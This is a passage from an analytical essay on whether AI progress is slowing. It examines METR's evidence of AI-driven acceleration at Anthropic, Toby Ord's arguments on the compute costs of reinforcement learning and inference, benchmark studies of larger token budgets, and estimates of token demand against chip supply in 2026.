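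The redactions matter most for METR's finding about the next 12 months. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would stop progress in that time. This is the study's most direct evidence about a wall, because it covers every input the sceptics expected to run out. But Anthropic removed the analysis behind it, and METR says its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project and that it isn't confident in its current view. The finding counts against an imminent wall at one company, but only as the opinion of people who saw the data.

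### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly helps researchers and rarely makes important contributions by itself. In Slack polls, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them quickly and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally faster.

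Greenblatt's model of research gives an idea of how the two are related. It is

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where research compute is the compute that runs experiments, which is separate from the compute for training the final model. With compute held constant, a 12-fold increase in labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast, about double what METR estimated from the benchmarks. Doubling the rate would take a 3.5-fold increase in labour. If the model is roughly right, either the staff overestimated their productivity or the gains didn't apply to all their work.

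In the spring, Anthropic had claimed that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold, ten times what its staff reported for Mythos Preview. Greenblatt disputes this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. His formula implies that a 40-fold increase in labour would speed up software progress 7.6 times. By November, METR had measured a doubling, which made Anthropic's estimate look too conservative unless the acceleration had other causes.

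Tadepalli proposes one such cause, growth in research compute, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Researchers who have more ideas and write code faster need more compute to test their work, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to increase research compute in proportion. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration then drops below 50%. Given the exponents, if labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain in logarithmic terms and compute for the rest. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%.

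If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, Anthropic would be advancing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, compared with about 1.5 times if AI accounts for 44%. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule out Tadepalli's explanation, because a company can run many more experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster. However, if Anthropic bought the extra research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, part of that compute's effect should be attributed to AI too. Data on Anthropic's research compute over the past two years would help settle how large the effect was, but dividing the credit would still depend on how AI's contribution is defined.

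The cause of the faster pace matters less for whether AI progress is hitting a wall than for forecasts of AI improving itself. Under either explanation, Anthropic found more inputs to research, and these still produced gains. If Tadepalli is right, though, the faster pace depends more on spending and would slow once Anthropic could no longer expand its research compute.

### What a combined index can hide

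ECI is good evidence against a general plateau because new, harder benchmarks replace the ones that models have saturated. But the index could keep rising if models improved quickly at mathematics and coding while stalling at writing or laboratory biology. Todd's guess about the mix of tasks in the two indices shows the same problem, because the choice of benchmarks determines whose progress looks fastest.

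Faulty benchmarks can also distort the scale. The logistic curve assumes that a strong enough model will score 100%, but no model could have done so legitimately on FrontierMath before Epoch corrected the faulty problems. A fitted curve would treat some of those impossible problems as very difficult, and so underrate the models that had solved nearly everything else.

The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so METR warns that AECI may exaggerate real improvement and limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Naam's figures on slower progress in real research come almost entirely from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic hasn't released data of that quality. The best evidence that progress is accelerating and the best evidence that it is slower on real work therefore come from different companies. To allow a proper comparison, Anthropic would have to publish its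 agents' monthly success rate on its researchers' own requests.

METR also says that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But METR could be underestimating the acceleration if AI is about to take over more of the research.

Finally, ECI plots scores against dates. A rise of 15 points a year looks the same whether each point takes as much compute as the last or ten times more. The index can therefore show that capability kept growing in 2026, but not whether each further gain was still worth the compute it took.

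## What each gain costs in training and running compute

Toby Ord has made the most detailed case that AI progress is becoming too expensive to continue at its recent pace. He argues that reasoning models gained most of their ability from thinking longer, and that reinforcement learning needs far more compute than longer reasoning to produce the same improvement.

### Ord's evidence from OpenAI's charts

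According to Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, growth in pre-training stalled in late 2024 and companies began adding compute to RL and to each answer. To separate the effects of the two, he compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6, which answers directly, with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. At the same answer length, RL raised the score only a little. But Sonnet 3.7 could make good use of about 30 times more tokens, and this longer reasoning accounted for most of its improvement.

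Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, got his exchange rate between RL and inference from the slopes of OpenAI's two charts of o1's scores on the AIME maths exam. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain:

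RL multiple = (inference multiple)²

Ten times more RL compute therefore has about the same effect as three times more inference compute. OpenAI later published the charts with relative values on the compute axes, which confirms that both axes cover a hundredfold range. A curve from the launch of o3 also supports the rule. It shows the score on another version of the exam rising from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more RL compute.

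This square relationship would arise if a model's attempts got longer in proportion to the number of training steps it had completed, because it moved on to harder problems. Ten times as many steps would then take a hundred times as much compute. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, a tenfold increase in compute raises it half as much as a tenfold increase in steps. Outsiders can't check whether attempts at OpenAI lengthened at that rate.

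Ord also compared successive models. OpenAI's o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks, which would fit another tenfold increase. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's RL compute, so that comparison can't test the rule.

Ord's paper estimates that matching the gain from one GPT generation through RL would take about a millionfold increase in RL compute. Ord counts a generation as a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, and cites two estimates that this is equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. His rule squares the inference increase to get the RL increase. The millionfold figure is much less certain than the paper's others because it combines two rough conversions, and one of the two inference estimates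 comes from board games. If the exponent in the rule were 1.5 instead of 2, the RL increase would be about 32,000-fold.

### How little a model learns from each attempt

Ord suggests a reason for these poor returns in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He measures the information a model receives in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. In pre-training, the model receives the correct token after every prediction. With a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, each correct token provides at most about 16 bits, and about 3 bits once the model predicts well.

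In RL with pass-or-fail scoring, the model receives at most one bit of information at the end of each attempt. DeepSeek's first R1 model used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an attempt at one of the long software tasks in METR's tests takes about a million output tokens. He estimates RL's overall disadvantage at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. The disadvantage is larger on tasks the model already does well, because an expected result carries less information. At a 90% success rate, the reward carries only about half a bit.

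Ord calls these upper limits on what a model could learn. A grader can also give partial credit, which provides more information than a pass or fail. And one bit about whether a program works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of an internet comment. The argument therefore can't be used to predict how much a given amount of RL will improve a model.

It does give a reason for Ord's view that RL mainly improves the skills companies train. Consistent with this view, Gemini 3.1 Pro's skill at ARC-AGI-2 puzzles did not carry over to the ARC-AGI-3 games, and OpenAI made smaller gains in biology than in scientific computing.

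### When RL stops being cheap

Each tenfold increase in RL adds more to the training bill than the last. The table applies Ord's arithmetic, counting pre-training as 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimated that the move from o1 to o3 was about the step from the first row to the second, so it took OpenAI almost no extra training compute. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI had already reached the third row. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected a further tenfold or hundredfold increase in RL to bring another jump or two in reasoning, after which gains would take much more compute. For Grok 4, a millionfold increase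 would mean replacing each chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size, and training would use as much electricity as the world uses in five years.

Companies would then have to rely on inference, which Ord describes as giving a model more time instead of more intelligence. He therefore forecast in February 2026 that progress would slow appreciably from 2027. In the same discussion with Tremlett, he said he expected companies to return to getting what they could from pre-training, making the future a mixture of 2025 and the years 2022 to 2024. OpenAI's pre-training loss began falling quickly again in 2026, which supports that part of the forecast. It is still unclear whether progress will slow in 2027.

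The table also doesn't show that companies should stop at the third row. The decision depends on how much they spend running the finished model. Let T be the cost of pre-training and I the cost of running the model over its lifetime. Going from the third row to the fourth costs an extra 9T. By Ord's exchange rate, the company could get the same gain by letting the model use three times as many tokens, which costs an extra 2I. RL is the cheaper choice if

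2I > 9T, or I > 4.5T

That condition is not extreme for a heavily used model. Ord notes that the leading companies already spend more on running their models than on training them. The step to the last row is much harder to justify, because it requires running costs of more than 45 times the cost of pre-training. Ord's arithmetic therefore gives a limit that rises with the number of customers.

### Whether RL only draws out what pre-training put in

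One reply to Ord is that RL may mostly teach a model to use abilities it already acquired in pre-training. If so, RL takes so much compute only when a company keeps trying to improve the same base model. A company that trains a better base model could return to the part of the curve where gains take little compute, and no one would need the millionfold increase Ord describes. Khatri and colleagues found that larger models have higher performance ceilings under the same RL recipe, which fits this account.

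Other evidence suggests that RL can do more. Nvidia reports that long RL training led its small model Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B to find ways of solving problems that the base model never produced, however many attempts it made. Ord also points out that RL, unlike training on human text, has a record of taking systems past human ability. DeepMind's Go programs are the usual example.

If RL mainly draws out abilities the base model already has, its gains should shrink quickly on that model and return with each new one. If RL creates new abilities, companies have more reason to keep paying for it on the same model. Laboratories could test which is true by applying the same amount of RL to base models of different sizes, but they haven't published such a comparison for their largest models. Until they do, Ord's slopes are best read as the returns to RL on models from about 2024 and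 2025.

### Longer tasks or more compute per task

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that rising compute per task does not necessarily make spending unsustainable. A model might use more compute because it is doing a bigger job, which would also cost more if a person did it, or because it is using more compute on a job of the same size. Only the second brings AI closer to costing more than human labour, so he proposes measuring the cost of a task as a fraction of what a person would charge for it.

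If a new model does a four-hour task for $40 where the old one did a two-hour task for $20, the cost per hour of work hasn't changed, and the company could repeat that kind of progress many times. If the new model does the four-hour task for $400, the cost per hour has risen tenfold, and the trend will stop once the model costs more than a person. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first, sustainable kind, although he thinks the models that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably relied on much higher spending. He gives no measurements, and says the data in his charts are invented for illustration.

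Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) divides cost by task length, using real but limited data from a METR chart of the time horizon each model reaches at different budgets. The cost per attempt in the last column is derived from his other figures.

| Worker | Length of task | Cost per hour of human work | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | about $13 | about $10 |
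| GPT-5 | 2 hours | about $120 | about $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | about $350 | about $525 |
| Human engineer | 2 hours | about $120 | about $240 |

Each model has a budget at which it is cheapest per hour of work, which Ord calls the sweet spot. Beyond that point, each extra dollar buys less work. At the sweet spot, rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Grok 4's rate had risen to $13 by the time its time horizon stopped growing. Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, and concluded that METR's trend was partly due to spending that companies can't keep increasing.

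Ord has since asked whether a model gains as much from ten times more tokens as a person gains from ten times more time. GPT-5's figures suggest that a single model gains less. Its time horizon rose 2.7-fold between the first two rows while the cost of an attempt rose about 25-fold, so each doubling of the horizon multiplied the cost by nearly ten. Greenblatt similarly guessed that, on tasks with easily checked answers, a model working near its limit might need eight times more compute to double its horizon.

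Greenblatt and Ord disagree about what happens from one model to the next, and Ord's data are mixed. GPT-5 handled longer tasks than o3 at about a third of the hourly rate, which is the kind of progress Greenblatt describes. But across all the models, those that handled longer tasks tended to have higher hourly rates, though Ord calls this correlation weak. Neither result is reliable. METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates, and Ord suspects they were several times too high. The chart also shows what an agent had achieved when its budget ran out, which understates what it could have done if it had planned for a small budget from the start.

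### Scores at larger token budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures how benchmark performance changes with inference compute. It tests six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The tests use two coding benchmarks, one mathematics benchmark, one medical benchmark and Humanity's Last Exam. The study also reuses the institute's results on two hacking benchmarks, for a partly different set of models.

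All the models used the same simple harness. When a conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older part with a summary so the model could continue. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each submission was correct. Each model attempted every task five times under each condition, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the main benchmarks and 50 to 100 million on the hacking benchmarks.

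McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at these limits with scores at the budgets evaluators normally use. The budgets grew by different factors, so the fourth column converts each gain to points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Tokens, usual and largest | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Curve at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | rising for all six models |
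| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | mixed, newer models mostly rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | mixed |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | mixed |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | flat for all six models |

A curve counts as flat here if, over the last doubling of tokens, the score rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase. Terminal-Bench was the clearest case of continued growth, gaining 1.3 points from a budget increase of only 37%. All ten models tested on the institute's 71 short hacking tasks were also still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had stopped improving because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had got stuck early and Claude Mythos Preview had already completed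 most of the steps.

On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while the later models mostly kept improving with larger budgets. A test with a small budget would therefore have understated the newer models more than the older ones, and anyone who looked for a wall in early 2026 by comparing scores at a fixed budget could have missed part of the improvement. But McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems, all from the public set, which newer models may have seen in training. The gain from larger budgets also varied a lot between models.

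SWE-bench Pro scores levelled off with models solving an average of 67% of tasks in a single attempt at the largest budget, close to the 70% ceiling implied by OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. More tokens can't help much with a task whose tests reject correct answers, so the flat curve is weak evidence about the value of inference compute in coding. The flat curve on HealthBench is harder to explain. Doctors wrote its scoring criteria, and the models may have lacked medical knowledge that more thinking can't supply. The language model that applied the criteria may also have failed to give better answers higher scores.

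These returns are lower than Ord's rule of thumb suggests. Going from 20% to 80% for a hundredfold increase is 30 points per tenfold increase, while the best result in the table is under 12. This is partly because Ord's rule describes the steepest part of the curve, and many of these models were already past it at the usual budget. The rule is therefore a poor guide to how much a larger budget will help a model that is already doing well.

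### What newer models do with the extra tokens

McFadyen and colleagues also broke down the improvement between generations by measuring how many tasks a model could solve in at least two attempts, how often it solved those tasks, and how many output tokens each solution took. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks analyzed and solved them more consistently on all but HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solution on four benchmarks, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, which have the hardest intellectual problems.

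The best way to spend a fixed budget also changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten separate attempts with a tenth of the tokens each solved 61% of questions, while one long attempt solved 42%. On FrontierMath the gain was under three points, and GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better with one long attempt. Newer models generally gained less from separate attempts, probably because they could recover from their own mistakes within a single run.

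The scoring favors the models because it counts an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later submitted a different answer. A user without an answer key would have to pick the right one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench.

### EdgeBench and day-long tasks

*EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed research group, measures time rather than tokens, which the AI Security Institute measured. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, large software projects, formal proofs and games, and each gives an agent at least 12 hours. People needed 57 hours per task on average. An agent can test its work locally, submit it to a hidden judge for feedback, and improve it. Five models attempted each task three times, and the score at any moment was the best result so far.

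The average score across all tasks followed an S-curve that the paper calls log-sigmoid. Khatri and colleagues fitted the same curve to RL, with compute in place of working time. The ByteDance team derives it by treating a task as a network of parts in which finished parts help the agent complete unfinished ones. If x is the finished share, the rate of progress with respect to the logarithm of time is proportional to x × (1 − x). Progress is slow at first because little is finished, and slow at the end because little remains.

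The fit is extremely close, and a curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the 12. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears, because a best-so-far score can't fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps. Other S-shaped curves also fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. Even for a straight line against the logarithm of time, the error was only 0.72. The data show diminishing returns but don't establish where the ceiling is.

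Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight. The second doubling of time added less than the first, which would look like a scaling wall if models never improved. But a new model raises scores at every time limit. GPT-5.5 scored as much in two hours as GPT-5.4 did in a little over six. Service interruptions may have lowered GPT-5.4's later scores, so the true gap could be smaller.

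ByteDance's team claims that the speed at which agents learn on the job doubles about every three months. The team chose 18 tasks on which models released since September 2025 did about equally well at first, then measured how much each model improved over the next two hours. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released 221 days earlier. The claimed rate is plausible because METR's time horizons doubled at a similar pace, but it is based on a small selection of tasks. The improvement also can't keep doubling, because scores are capped at 100.

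EdgeBench shows that the agents learn something during a run. Over 12 hours on 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked continuously, compared with 36.1 for the best of six fresh two-hour attempts. But the benchmark measures hours, not tokens or dollars. A model that gets more done in two hours may also use more tokens and cost more, so EdgeBench doesn't show whether the faster learning was also cheaper.

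### Price per token and price per solved task

Epoch AI has objected to Ord that the price of a given level of capability falls quickly, and his own charts support this. If o3 needed a third of o1's tokens and GPT-5 needed a third of o3's, the tokens required for a fixed score fell about ninefold in under a year. Ord is concerned with the price of the best performance available at any moment, which may keep rising. A company that always buys the newest model at its highest setting may therefore pay more each year, even as last year's level of performance gets cheaper.

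Buyers usually see a price per million tokens, which says little about either. What matters more is the cost of a solved task:

cost per solved task = tokens per attempt × price per token / success rate

In a hypothetical example, an engineer takes an hour to do a job by hand, which costs $120 at Ord's figure, and two invented models can attempt it. Model A costs $5 per million tokens, uses 2 million tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Model B costs $10 per million tokens, uses 3 million tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. An engineer needs 15 minutes to check each result and does the job by hand if the model has failed.

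| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $10 |
| Cost of one attempt | $10 | $30 |
| Cost per solved task | $20 | $37.50 |
| Cost per solved task, including checks | $80 | $75 |
| Average cost of getting the job done | $100 | $84 |

Model A is cheaper by the first three measures, but Model B costs the company less overall. The last row adds together the attempt, the $30 check and the engineer's work on the failures, which comes to $60 for Model A (half of $120) and $24 for Model B (a fifth of $120). Model B would still cost less if checking were free, because it saves $36 of human work for $20 more in tokens.

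Ord's figures for GPT-5 give very different results for short and long jobs under the same calculation. A 45-minute job costs about $10 to attempt, and GPT-5 fails half the time. If an engineer redoes the failures, the average cost is about $55 plus checking, compared with $90 for the engineer alone. A two-hour job costs $240 to attempt and another $120 on average for the failures, for a total of $360, compared with $240 for the engineer alone. METR's expenditure horizon similarly compares an agent with a person given the same budget.

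Retrying does not always make up for a low success rate. It does not help on tasks a model always fails, which for GPT-5 were about a third of METR's longer tasks. Failed attempts can also cost far more in total than successful ones. Astra's benchmark run on FrontierMath Erdős cost about $10,000 per counted solution, although neither successful attempt cost more than $250.

Reliability also has a cost. Ord suggests that if a model fails at a constant rate per minute of human work, one that completes 70-minute tasks half the time for $100 should complete one-minute tasks 99% of the time for about $1.43. A company could then get more reliable results by splitting work into small pieces, where the work allows it. The estimate depends heavily on the constant failure rate. Ord cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate per minute falls as tasks get longer, and its estimates of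 the task length that models can complete 99% of the time differ from METR's by a factor of 20.

Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8. If both models used the same number of tokens, Fable 5 would have to succeed twice as often to match Opus 4.8's cost per solved task, which is impossible wherever Opus 4.8 already succeeds more than half the time. Fable 5 could still be cheaper for the hour-long job above once the engineer's time is counted. If its higher price added $10 to each attempt, a success rate about eight percentage points higher would save enough of that time to cover the difference.

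## Demand for tokens and the compute shortage of 2026

A company that can get a job done with AI for less may still spend more in total, because it may give AI many more jobs. Alderson, a software developer, describes a potentially "infinite demand loop" in which every better model changes how people work, and the new way of working uses about ten times the resources. On this view, the world will keep needing more compute as long as there is no scaling wall. The chip shortage at AI companies in spring 2026 was consistent with this argument, but it is weak evidence against a wall by itself, since demand also grows when more people start using existing models.

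### From better models to more compute

Three quantities determine how much compute it takes to serve customers:

serving compute = number of tasks × tokens per task × compute per token

If customers delegate twice as many tasks and each task uses three times as many tokens, the compute needed to serve them rises sixfold, assuming compute per token stays the same. A sixfold fall in compute per token would cancel the increase. This calculation leaves out the compute laboratories need for training and research.

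Longer tasks use more tokens. Alderson guesses that coding with an agent takes around 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. But a better model may reach the answer more directly, as newer models often did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) report in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Claude Mythos Preview needed fewer tokens than Anthropic's Opus models for the same problem, which offset much of its higher price per token.

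Better models also make more tasks worth delegating, as long as checking the result takes less effort than doing the work. Companies may run out of people to check the results. In Demirer and colleagues' study, software releases rose far less than coding activity. A company that compares its token bill with what it ships may decide to buy fewer tokens, even if the models keep getting better.

The argument also assumes that when tokens get cheaper, customers buy so many more that total spending rises. Finally, it assumes that laboratories will keep buying compute for training. That depends on whether investors and lenders keep funding them, and on whether each gain is still worth its cost, which Ord and the Stanford AI100 panel both doubt.

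### How much use rises when prices fall

Economists describe the response to a price with an elasticity, written e here. In a simple model,

tokens used = k × price^(−e)

spending = k × price^(1 − e)

where k represents how much customers want at a given price. If e is 0.5 and the price halves, use rises by 41% and spending falls by 29%. If e is 1.5, use rises 2.8-fold and spending rises by 41%. The same arithmetic applies to compute when tokens get cheaper because each one takes less compute to produce. Total compute then rises only if e is above 1.

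When greater efficiency increases total use of a resource, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Technology executives cited it in early 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap R1 model caused share prices to fall. Kan and colleagues think the executives were right, because a "Great GPU Shortage" followed 16 months later.

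The shortage doesn't show that the price elasticity of demand, e, is above 1, because better models and new customers also raise k, the demand at a given price. If token use grows tenfold while the price halves, attributing all the growth to the price cut gives an elasticity of ln 10 / ln 2, or about 3.3. But most of those tokens might have sold at the old price too.

Anthropic's price cuts in September 2026 come closer to a test. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company says that Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by 14% in October. If all that revenue had come from customers who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, they would have run about 1.9 times as many tasks, which implies an elasticity of about 1.3. But Anthropic sells other models and gained new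 customers that month, so the true elasticity could be much higher or lower.

### How many tokens the chips can produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (25 May 2026) estimates how many tokens the world's stock of Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation, could produce. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million of the faster GB300. Together they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumes that all of them serve Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

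A model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, and calculation speed is the bottleneck. In decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time. The bottleneck is then moving data, because for each token the chips have to fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation from memory.

A single rack holds 72 chips and serves many users together. For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, Epoch AI calculates that a GB200 rack serving B users needs about 1.5 × B milliseconds for calculation and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds for moving data. The rack can calculate for some requests while it moves data for others, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

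time = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B

The rack spends the 869 milliseconds fetching the model's parameters, which takes the same time however many users share it. Adding users therefore adds little time until B reaches 869. Beyond that, calculation takes longer than moving data, and the rack's output stays near 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second.

Racks run slower in practice, so Epoch AI adjusted its model to match 111 published test runs, in which the chips achieved about 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. That lowered its estimate to 400,000 tokens a second per GB200 rack. The 27,000 GB200 racks sold by then could produce nearly 11 billion tokens a second at that rate, and the 21,000 GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion.

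Longer prompts sharply reduce the number of tokens these chips can write. With 25,000 input tokens, which is typical of a coding agent, they could write 6 billion tokens a second. With 128,000, they could write only 0.5 billion. The longest prompts are 16 times as long as the shortest but cut output 40-fold.

Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year, in line with the total computing power of the world's AI chips. The total speed of the chips' memory is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year. Supply for long requests could therefore grow a little faster for a while, because memory now limits them, but computing power sets the long-run pace.

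### Estimates of demand

There is no public figure for the number of tokens customers want, so Epoch AI used proxies. Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second, probably counting both input and output. At eight input tokens per output token, that is about 130 million output tokens a second. Exponential View, a research newsletter, put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. At the same ratio, about 560 million of those would be output tokens. The Blackwell chips could have generated several times that many, except with the longest prompts.

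The higher estimates apply the habits of today's heaviest users to their whole profession. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens each per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy 25 million output tokens at Kimi K2.6's prices. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of engineers used AI as heavily as Meta's staff, they would need about 0.2 billion output tokens a second. At Apple's limit, they would need about 4 billion.

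The upper figure is much further from actual demand than the lower one. It assumes that about 14 million engineers each spend $300 a day, the maximum that one of the world's richest companies allows some of its staff. That would total over $1 trillion a year, while Anthropic's annualised revenue in October was $81 billion. The 4 billion is better read as demand that could develop than as demand that companies were failing to meet in May.

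Epoch AI puts the growth of demand at about ten times a year, based on the increase in Google's tokens and Exponential View's total.

### When demand would pass supply

If supply grows 3.4-fold and demand tenfold each year, they are equal after t years, when supply × 3.4^t = demand × 10^t. Solving for t gives

t = ln(supply / demand) / ln(10 / 3.4)

If supply is 6 billion tokens a second and demand is 2 billion, a value within Epoch AI's range, demand overtakes supply after about a year. With the most generous combination, a supply of 20 billion and demand of 0.2 billion, this takes about four years. If supply is 0.5 billion and demand is 4 billion, demand already exceeds supply.

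The crossing time depends as much on the growth rate as on the starting point. Google's total rose about sevenfold in the year to May 2026, but traffic through its developer service had risen only fourfold in the year to the autumn. The table shows the crossing time at each rate.

| Supply and demand (billion output tokens a second) | Demand grows 10-fold a year | 7-fold | 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
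| 6 and 2 | 1.0 years | 1.5 years | 6.8 years |
| 20 and 0.2 | 4.3 years | 6.4 years | 28 years |
| 0.5 and 4 | already exceeded | already exceeded | already exceeded |

The starting date is also uncertain, because Epoch AI counted chips sold by the end of 2025 but took its demand figures from spring 2026. If the projection starts at the end of 2025, demand overtakes supply at the end of 2026 in the middle case. If supply had first grown for five months at its usual rate, to about 10 billion, demand would overtake it about a year later, in late 2027.

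At tenfold growth in demand, a threefold error in either number moves the date by about a year. The estimate leaves out several things that could be that large.

Model size is one uncertainty. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5, whose output tokens cost 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6's, is a significantly larger model. If the models that customers want need three times as much compute per token, demand exceeds supply immediately in the middle case. The proxies also count input and output tokens together. If Google's requests had 25 input tokens per output token instead of eight, its output would be about 46 million tokens a second instead of 130 million.

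Epoch AI counted only Blackwell chips, and including the rest of the world's AI computing power could multiply supply by up to 2.5. But it also assumed that every Blackwell chip serves customers, while Anthropic used at most 27% of its compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If the whole industry divided its compute that way, the two corrections together would reduce the 6 billion to about 4 billion, and the crossing would come after eight months instead of twelve.

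More efficient software can ease the shortage. DeepSeek claims that, for prompts of a million tokens, its V4-Pro model needs 27% as much computation per token as its V3.2 model and 10% as much memory to store the conversation. Such savings postpone a shortage if customers ask for the same work, but they can also create new demand because some jobs become worth doing at the lower cost.

Epoch AI concluded that a compute crunch was probably near, particularly for agents with long prompts, but called its estimates highly uncertain. Its calculation supports the warning about long prompts much better than it supports any specific date for the crunch.

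### Rationing and prices

Companies can respond to a shortage by raising prices or limiting use. Anthropic limited use by reducing customers' quotas during peak hours and giving them incentives to work at other times. Alderson had predicted much the same when he compared AI companies with early broadband providers, which struggled at busy times. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it had long operated where "customer demand exceeds available compute".

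Other changes raised prices, some less visibly. In April OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, twice the price of GPT-5.4. Anthropic offered Opus 4.7 as a direct replacement for Opus 4.6 but changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The company said the same text could now take up to 35% more tokens, which Kan and colleagues treat as a price rise of up to 35%. The tokenizer change also means some growth in token counts reflects no extra work.

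Both companies also charged more for faster service. OpenAI's priority service cost 2.5 times the normal rate and promised specific speeds. Fast mode offered about 2.5 times the speed for six times the price, and Kan and colleagues report that many of their own engineers preferred it to a slightly better model at normal speed. Such customers are not very sensitive to price, so the companies could keep prices high for the most valuable work even if most users wanted cheaper tokens.

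Epoch AI expected a compute crunch to raise the price of access to the best models while everyday users moved to smaller ones. The predicted price rise fits the spring better than the autumn. Besides the cut in the cost of Opus tasks, Anthropic said Claude Fable 5.1 did typical work for about 25% less than Fable 5. It attributed both reductions to lower prices and greater efficiency, and said they didn't reduce its profit margins. The price cuts don't prove that the shortage had ended, because a company that limits use with quotas can lower prices and still have unmet demand.

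### Token counts

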